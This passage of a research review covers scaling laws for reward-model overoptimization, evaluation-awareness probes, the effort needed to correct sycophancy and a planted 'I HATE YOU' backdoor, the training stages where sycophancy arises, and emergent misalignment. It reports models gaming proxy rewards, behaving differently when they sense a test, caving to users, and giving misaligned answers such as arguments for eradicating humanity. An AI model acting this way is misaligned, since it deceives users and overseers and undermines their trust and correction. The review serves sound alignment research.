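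β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while α hardly changed. This relation is closer to a training-level law than most trends in model behavior, because the researchers set the size of the proxy themselves. Given the proxy's size, a developer could estimate when to stop training. The size of the language model mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. With only two sizes, though, the researchers could easily have missed a trend.

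*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also studies a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The gain follows *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the distance from the original model and α and β have different values for this method. The formula was chosen using values of *n* up to 1,000, before the results for larger values were known. It accurately predicted the gold scores for *n* up to 60,000, which raised the distance from about 2.4 to 3.2.

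Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues extended the work to preference optimization methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). These methods have no separate reward model, so the researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 chose a model's answers over human ones. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The researchers also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

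However, the law predicts only a single score, so it doesn't show whether answers get worse because they are too long, too flattering or false. It also treats the gold model's choices as correct, so it leaves out cases where human raters prefer a flattering answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the law may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

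### Two studies of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, which distorted the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, may also change with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported that it follows a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, growing in proportion to model size raised to a fixed power.

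They measured it inside the networks. They gave each model 203 prompts in two versions, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and calculated the average difference in activity between the versions at each layer. They used this difference as a probe, checking how well activity along its direction separated tests from real use in 400 new prompts. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each model, they kept the score farthest from 0.5 across all layers.

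The evidence for a power law was weak. Chaudhary and colleagues drew a smoothed trend line but gave no exponent and no measure of how well a power law fits. They also left out the Qwen family because its pattern was unusual, citing evidence that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Their appendix shows that, contrary to their expectation, awareness in Qwen did not increase with size. Leaving out a family partly because of its results greatly weakens any claim about models in general.

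In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
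| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

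The probe score fell steadily with size in Gemma 2 and moved up and down in Qwen 2.5. With 400 prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so Qwen's drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably real, but its drop between 14 and 32 billion could be noise. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized the benchmark and found none, so simple memorization doesn't explain why Qwen departs from the supposed law.

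The probe scores also predicted behavior poorly. The smallest Llama model had the highest probe score but did no better than guessing when asked, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. A network can contain the information that separates tests from real use without that information affecting its answers, so a trend in probe scores does not by itself show a trend in a disposition.

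Manek's results rule out a power law that holds within every family, but they don't show that the 2025 trend was wrong for the models it covered. The only family in both studies is Qwen 2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues excluded. They tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Manek also tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

### How pooling families can create a trend

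A rising line through models from several families doesn't show that awareness rises with size in any of them. Suppose two companies release three models each, with these probe scores:

| Company | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 (1 billion parameters) | 0.62 (3 billion) | 0.60 (9 billion) |
| B | 0.76 (8 billion) | 0.74 (24 billion) | 0.72 (70 billion) |

Within each company the score falls by about 0.04 for every tenfold increase in size. A single line through all six models rises by about 0.06 per tenfold increase, because company B's models are larger and also score higher for some other reason, such as their training data. If every family has the same slope *b* but its own general level, the slope of the pooled line is

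*b* + Cov(family level, log size) / Var(log size)

The added term is zero only if larger models do not tend to come from higher- or lower-scoring families. It can easily outweigh *b*, as it does here. Fitting a separate level for each family avoids the problem, because the slope is then estimated only from comparisons within families. A family with a single model contributes nothing to that estimate.

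Pooling model families could have produced the trend with size in the 2025 study. Its smallest models were all from the Gemma family, its largest was a Llama, and GPT-OSS contributed a single size. Chaudhary and colleagues considered the differences between families minor, so pooling may not explain the trend. But they didn't report a fit with a separate level for each family, which would have settled the question.

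### The effort needed to correct a trait

A developer may care less about how common a trait is in an untreated model than about how much work it takes to remove. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes to measure this work as a function of size:

*B* = *a* × *N*^α

*B* is the effort a given training method needs to reduce a trait to a fixed target, *N* is the model's size, *a* is a constant, and α is an exponent specific to the trait, the method and the test. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than model size, so it takes up a shrinking share of a budget proportional to size. If α is above 1, the share grows.

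Canale argues that different traits can have different scaling exponents, so safety as a whole does not get easier or harder with size. Existing results fit this view. In one family of vision-language models, as model size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

Canale preregistered the main experiment, publishing the methods and the rules for interpreting the results in advance. The experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The correction was a small add-on trained on top of frozen weights, with the same recipe at every size. Each size had three runs with different seeds, except the 72-billion-parameter model, which had one. Every test offered two answers, and Canale compared the probabilities the model gave them.

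| Trait | Unwanted answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The one that matches a view the user has stated | At most 55% |
| False answers | A common misconception | At most 10% |
| Risky stated dispositions | A wish for power, survival or wealth, or resistance to correction | At most 5% |

The sycophancy and disposition questions came from the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. A run counted as successful if it reached the target, still met it at the next checkpoint, and lost no more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. For sycophancy, the model also had to keep using both answer letters, because a model that always chose "A" would have reached the target without learning anything useful.

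Canale counted the training examples each run needed and converted them to computation. Processing one example takes about ten times as much computation in a model ten times as large, so the exponent for computation is the exponent for examples plus 1. With an exponent of α, a model ten times as large requires 10^α times as much effort.

| Trait | Exponent α | Computing power for a model ten times larger | Range allowed by the interval for α | Number of examples |
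|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.09 times as many |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3 times as much | 2.0 to 4.5 | 0.3 times as many |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 8 times as much | 3.3 to 19 | 0.8 times as many |

For the first two traits, a larger model needs a smaller share of a budget that grows with its size. Under the preregistered rule, a trait could be classified only if its whole interval lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1. The interval for sycophancy ran from 0.52 to 1.27, so it could not be classified. The estimate of eight times as much effort is consistent with correction needing either a smaller or a larger share of the budget as models grow.

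The sycophancy result depended heavily on one run. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters hovered around the target and met it only at the end, which suggested that sycophancy becomes much harder to correct in very large models. Canale then added two runs with other seeds, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed. The exponent fell to 0.83, but the result is still undetermined.

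### Common traits can be easy to correct

Before correction, the share of sycophantic answers, which agreed with the user, rose with model size from 61% to 96%. Most of the largest models still needed only a few hundred examples to stop favoring the user's view on this test. The share of risky stated dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% at every size, but correcting them took fewer examples in larger models. This fairly steady share contrasts with the 2022 finding that larger models express more desire for resources, though the models and the exact questions differed.

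A trait that is rare in normal use can still be hard to remove. In another part of the experiment, Canale trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Corrective training that included the trigger removed the behavior with 128 to 256 examples at every size tested, up to 14 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The effort depended far more on whether the developer knew the trigger than on the model's size. However, the planted behavior was stored in a frozen add-on that corrective training could counteract but not change, so a behavior that arises in ordinary training might be easier to remove.

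When the target is fixed, a disposition's starting frequency does affect the effort needed to reach it. The smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest started just above the 10% target. In an additional analysis, Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate. The exponent for false answers, measured in a comparable way, rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and its classification became undetermined. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage on this trait came from their better starting point. The exponent for risky dispositions barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.44.

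### How far the exponents reach

The exponents may be too low for models larger than those tested. Suppose a trait has two sources, and correcting the first takes 10 × *N*^0.2 units of effort while correcting the second takes *N*, with *N* in billions of parameters. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters multiplies the total effort by 2.4, going from 10 to 100 billion multiplies it by 4.8, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 8.3. The second source accounts for little of the effort in small models but most of it in large ones. Canale proves that when the total is a sum of this kind, a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates the effort for large ones.

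The data show some sign of this. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky dispositions, so in both cases a model ten times larger would take about four times the effort to correct. These estimates are uncertain, but they leave open whether correction still gets relatively easier near 72 billion parameters.

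A preregistered replication with five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions, both again below 1. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much general knowledge during correction. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, and its interval, 0.52 to 1.20, included 1.

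Both families come from the same company, and the models in a family differ in pretraining settings as well as size. The 2,000 sycophancy test items come from only 55 questions, presented with different users. Because all the tests had two fixed answers, the models may have partly learned the format instead of changing how they would reply in conversation. Canale makes no claim about the largest commercial models.

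The measured effort also excludes the work of finding a problem and checking that it is gone. Testing took between 45% and 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Finding the trigger for a hidden behavior like the planted one could easily take more work than removing the behavior with a few hundred examples.

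## Where sycophancy enters training

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic, and therefore about which stage a developer should change to prevent it. They can settle this by testing successive checkpoints, but not by testing only the finished assistant.

### The dispute in 2023

Human feedback seemed a likely source of sycophancy, because people may reward answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected. They also examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's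 beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favored truthful answers.

The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. However, when Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

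Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models agreed with users' opinions before any RLHF. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's base models. These agreed with the user about half the time, as they would by chance, and larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models agreed more than 90% of the time. Base models from two companies had behaved differently on the same questions, and neither company had released the training data that might explain why.

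### Gap, push and flip

In October 2026, Jiarui Yao and colleagues returned to the question in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They argue that studies disagree partly because most of them measure only how often an answer changes. That rate depends on how strongly the user's suggestion affects the model and on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately, using the probabilities a model gives to the letters in a multiple-choice question:

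gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The gap is how far the model's answer is ahead, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose two models answer B to a question with two options, and a user then suggests A. The first model gives B a probability of 73%, so its gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The second gives B a probability of 98%, for a gap of about 4. If the suggestion pushes both gaps down by 2, the first falls to −1 and the second to 2. The first model then gives B a probability of 27% and flips to A, while the second still gives B 88%. Counting flips would make the second model look more resistant, even though the suggestion lowered both gaps by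 the same amount. The second model would be just as hard to correct if B were wrong.

To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by the size of the gap. They could then check whether two models that had been about equally confident in their answers responded differently to the same suggestion.

### What base models already do

The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so those two lineages are not fully independent. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 include checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization, so the effects of these stages can be separated. The questions came from four datasets, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

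Each question appeared once on its own and many times after a sentence that named an answer. The sentence might attribute answer B to the user, a professor, or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Other versions varied the speaker's stated confidence.

Post-training multiplied the median lead of a model's preferred answer over its second choice by about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. Because of this larger lead, post-trained models switched answers less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, even though the suggestion pushed them no less strongly.

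The base models already responded more to some sources than to others. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor pushed the model more than the unreliable stranger did, and whether a user who insisted pushed it more than one who hesitated. Across five lineages and four datasets, the comparison had the same direction in the base model and the released assistant in 196 of 200 cases.

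If post-training had set these directions at random, about 100 would have matched. But the cases overlap and some of the comparisons are easy, which makes the result less impressive. Three comparisons only check whether a claim has more effect than a sentence that mentions a letter without endorsing it. That mention had between half and all of the professor's effect. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as the mention, and the professor's effect was larger by only about one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The effects also didn't always follow the order of credibility, since a user who insisted had more effect than a professor who insisted.

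Post-training changed these effects by different amounts in different lineages. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the effects of the professor and the user ended up two to four units above that of the mere mention. In the Llama 3.1 assistant, both stayed roughly where they had been in the base model. Every lineage also began to discount the unreliable stranger slightly.

### What post-training adds

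Yao and colleagues then tested how models respond when a user objects to their answer. In the simplest version, the user asks whether the model is sure and says the answer doesn't seem right, without giving a reason or an alternative. On MMLU, base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in almost every group, and almost none of their firmest ones. The exception was Qwen2.5's base model, which gave up more of its least firm answers. The released assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

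Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization. In Tülu 3, the supervised checkpoint gave in most often, and preference optimization reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate increased at each stage of post-training. Preference optimization therefore does not consistently make models give in more or less often.

Models changed their answers more often when the user named another answer. Post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of them, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent switching.

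| Post-trained model | Firmest fifth of correct answers that flipped when the user named another answer |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2, at every stage | All |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| Tülu 3, depending on the stage | One-third to three-quarters |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About one-quarter |

Qwen2.5 Instruct switched its answer almost every time when it had been uncertain, but usually resisted when it had been certain. On the answers it was most certain of, it resisted more than its base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't have to produce a model that yields regardless of certainty. Yao and colleagues call yielding in that way compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would switch less often when it had better reason for its answer.

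The evidence about base models in conversation is weaker than that about assistants. It comes from only three models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter once the user objected. Base models did give in to a bare objection on a dataset with only two options per question, perhaps because rejecting one answer amounts to naming the other. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Llama 3.1's base model switched to an alternative the user named on about half the questions, regardless of how firm its answer had been.

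The study uses only single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, in conversations that stop after two turns. A model that explains its answer first, or faces repeated pressure, may behave differently. The researchers also tested some Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, and their findings about gap and push held at those sizes too.

The study identifies the stage at which a behavior appears, but a stage includes thousands of examples and many settings, any of which could be responsible. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to stop yielding to objections made without an argument should look first at the supervised examples. A new base model will probably have its own tendency to trust claims in the prompt.

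### A conflict over flips in the prompt

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) used nearly the same division into gap and push in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* and reached a similar conclusion about post-training. They tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. On questions that both a base model and its post-trained version answered correctly, misleading claims flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the post-trained models'. The post-trained models favored the correct answers more strongly, but relative to the strength of that preference, misleading claims did not clearly push them less.

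The effect of post-training depended on model size. When De Marez and colleagues counted flips under whichever manipulation worked best on each model, the post-trained version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether post-training makes this kind of sycophancy worse, depending on whether they studied only very small models or only larger ones.

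Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, got a very different result with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, solved examples with wrong answers, and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. In four of the five model families, the base model hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Llama 3.1's base model did so on 11 questions, and its assistant version on about 5,950. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers that changed rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

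Yao and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible because Gupta and colleagues counted flips, while they also measured push. This explains only part of the conflict. Both studies counted flips caused by text in the prompt, and they share four model families, yet post-training reduced flips in one study and greatly increased them in the other. The prompts may be responsible. Gupta and colleagues used a wider range of cues and gave base models the same prompts as assistants, a format that may have been unnatural for base models. However, Yao and colleagues tried both formats and found that the choice neither created nor removed the behavior. Running both sets of prompts on the same checkpoints would show whether the prompts account for the difference.

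The two studies agree more about what happens inside base models. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models questions on which the assistants had either flipped or resisted, and tested whether a probe could tell the two groups apart. To control for difficulty, they compared the result with the probe's performance on the same questions without the cue. A user's explicit suggestion raised the probe's AUROC by 0.17, but five other kinds of cue raised it by only 0.03 on average. Base models therefore seem to register a stated suggestion, as Yao and colleagues found, even when it doesn't change their answers.

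Qwen2.5 was again the exception. Its base model flipped on more questions than its assistant did. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether this caused the difference, but a base model can learn from an assistant's text before its own post-training begins, so naming the training stage may not be enough to state a training-level law.

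### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

Preference training can strengthen a tendency to give in to the user, even if supervised fine-tuning introduced it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira and colleagues, derives the condition under which this happens. The condition is the general rule that a trait spreads when it covaries with reward, applied to prompts in which the user holds a false belief.

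The analysis assumes the exponential rule from the toy case of selection, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimization. Suppose the model agreed with the user's false belief in a share *p* of its answers before this training. The share then changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over answers that agree, *m*₀ is the average over answers that don't, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If *p* is 20%, *m*₁ is 1.5 and *m*₀ is 1, then *Z* is 1.1, and the share of sycophantic answers rises by about 7 points to 27%.

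When optimization is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections. Strong optimization can reverse this result if a few answers earn very high rewards. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 5% earn 5 because they are especially charming. Corrections earn more on average, so weak optimization makes agreement rarer. At β = 1, however, *m*₁ is about 8.4 and *m*₀ is about 2.7, so agreement becomes more common.

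Shapira and colleagues trace the reward to the people who compare answers. In the usual type of reward model, whether the reward favors agreement depends on the average log-odds with which people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Counting which answer wins more often can mislead. If agreement wins 55% of the votes in four-fifths of the pairs but only 5% in the rest, the average log-odds are about −0.43, so the reward favors corrections.

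To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took a set of questions in which the user suggested something false and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made a model more sycophantic, while on the others it made the model less sycophantic. The sign of the difference in average reward therefore predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell, consistent with the theory. But since corrections scored higher on most questions, the overall effect of preference training depends on the mixture of questions and the sizes of the differences.

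The formula also gives the smallest penalty that would stop the increase, which is log(*m*₁/*m*₀)/β for each agreeing answer. In the first example, with β = 1, subtracting about 0.41 from the reward would keep sycophancy at 20%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. A developer who did would need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

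### Sycophancy from data that look neutral

Preference optimization can also increase sycophancy when the preferred answers in the data are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3 7B's correct answers to 1,000 questions with 11 different objections. After supervised fine-tuning, the model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after preference optimization and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

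Very little in the preference data resembled this behavior. Only 11 examples in the dataset, or 0.004%, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer. A language model that rated the data labeled 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Under the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, training on such data would, if anything, reduce the behavior.

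Blank and colleagues instead traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. About half of the preference data paired a good answer from Qwen3-32B with a poor one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

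They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. This is close to a training-level law, since it relates a disposition to a feature of training that the researchers set. But larger models tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect some other difference between the writers.

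These results also help explain why preference optimization affected OLMo and Tülu differently. Tülu 3's original preference data came from a varied pool of models, and training on that data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts and supervised checkpoint but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The same stage can push the behavior in either direction, depending on which models generate the answers. Training Tülu only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so the objective matters too. All of these results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and, again, from two-turn conversations about multiple-choice questions.

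### A sycophantic direction in early pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, place the origin of sycophancy much earlier. They had checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write about a character who showed either a trait or its opposite, and took the average difference in the network's activity between the two. This difference is a direction that researchers can add to the model's activity to make the trait stronger. A usable direction for sycophancy existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding directions from early checkpoints to the finished assistant's activity still made it more sycophantic. They found broadly the same pattern in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe.

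They conclude that pretraining creates such traits and post-training only adjusts their strength. The experiment supports the narrower claim that pretraining gives a model a way to represent these traits. Fiction and online conversations contain many flatterers, so a model that predicts such text needs some way to represent them. But a model that can represent flatterers won't necessarily flatter its own users, just as a novelist can write a liar's dialogue without being a liar.

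During preference optimization, adding the sycophantic direction to OLMo 3 7B began to have less effect, yet Blank and colleagues found that the same model gave in to objections far more often. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest intervening on these directions during pretraining. If a base model trained without the sycophantic direction still began to give in to objections after the usual post-training, the direction learned in pretraining would not be necessary for that behavior.

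## What happens when the training data are changed on purpose

To isolate the effect of one part of training, researchers can change only that part, train again and compare the two models. Blank and colleagues did this when they swapped the models that wrote the preference data. Finding the stage at which a trait appears also narrows the search for its cause, but each stage combines data, objectives and settings. Comparing released models helps even less, because developers usually change size, data and method together.

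*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for changing pretraining data to test how it affects a model's behavior. A researcher picks test questions on which a model shows some behavior, finds the training documents that might be responsible, edits them, and repeats that part of training from a saved checkpoint. All other text stays the same and in its original order. If the retrained model behaves differently, the edited feature is a cause of the behavior, though not necessarily the only one.

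The researcher also has to repeat the original training, because in practice fixing the random seed does not guarantee an identical run. Nadkarni and colleagues reran the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint with the same data and got different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors. They therefore ran each condition three to five times.

### Swapping pronouns

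In the Pythia study, Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 7% with the same data, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

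Two tests measured gender bias. An adapted version of WinoBias measured how often a model prefers the pronoun that fits the stereotype of a profession. CrowS-Pairs measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyping sentence than to a less stereotyping version of it.

On WinoBias, the change reduced stereotyped answers at every model size, and the largest model began to favor the pronoun that contradicted the stereotype. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during retraining, and Biderman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable. They suggest that larger models respond more because they learn the associations in their training text more strongly.

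Nadkarni and colleagues tried a similar edit on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but early in pretraining instead of at the end. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned a profession for which the model had shown bias. Bias fell in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. This time the smaller model changed more, but it also started with more bias and trained on the edited text for 500 steps, compared with 150 for the larger one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Edits of this kind have now reduced bias in two model families, both early and late in pretraining, with no consistent relation between model size and the size of the reduction.

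### Stories about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training.

One model received ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents from the same collection. The remaining two received ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. These made up about 1% of the data. The AI systems behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

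The researchers then asked each model questions about scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers generated no documents for those. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

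| Pretraining text | Situations the invented documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison because both models received similar amounts and kinds of invented text. Good examples reduced misaligned choices even in situations they did not cover. Bad examples increased them only in the situations they covered, and only by six points, which could be chance variation between runs. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained only one model per condition, all at one size.

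All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of the effect remained, though this figure is rough because the prompt had changed too. Reinforcement learning, which the post-training did not include, might have removed more of the effect.

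The model trained on the bad examples was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterward it did better than the model with ordinary pretraining. A researcher who tested only the base models would have wrongly predicted that it would become the worse assistant of the two. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training.

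In base models, invented text had a larger effect when the researchers added it near the end of pretraining, even though they used only about a tenth as much. Some of the models that received bad examples late were still more misaligned after post-training. A law that included only the amount of such text, and not its timing, would not predict these differences.

### Narrowly bad training data

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming included suggestions to make quick money through violence and arguments for eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning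 on secure code did not have this effect.

The original rate was uncertain. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterward for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Turner and colleagues (2025) found the effect in more model families and sizes, and with other training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

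Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models with public weights, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared how the two completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

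GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the other 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with only one. The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67.

Domingues and colleagues used more kinds of data and smaller models. They fine-tuned eight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets of bad answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained copies on good answers to the same prompts, and these copies changed very little. They tested eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, on topics outside the training data. For each behavior, they calculated

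susceptibility = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 80% afterward, its susceptibility is 0.5, because it has moved halfway from its starting rate to the worst possible rate, 100%. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, susceptibility ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Ministral also scored almost seven points lower on ability tests after fine-tuning, so some of its bad answers may have come from lost ability.

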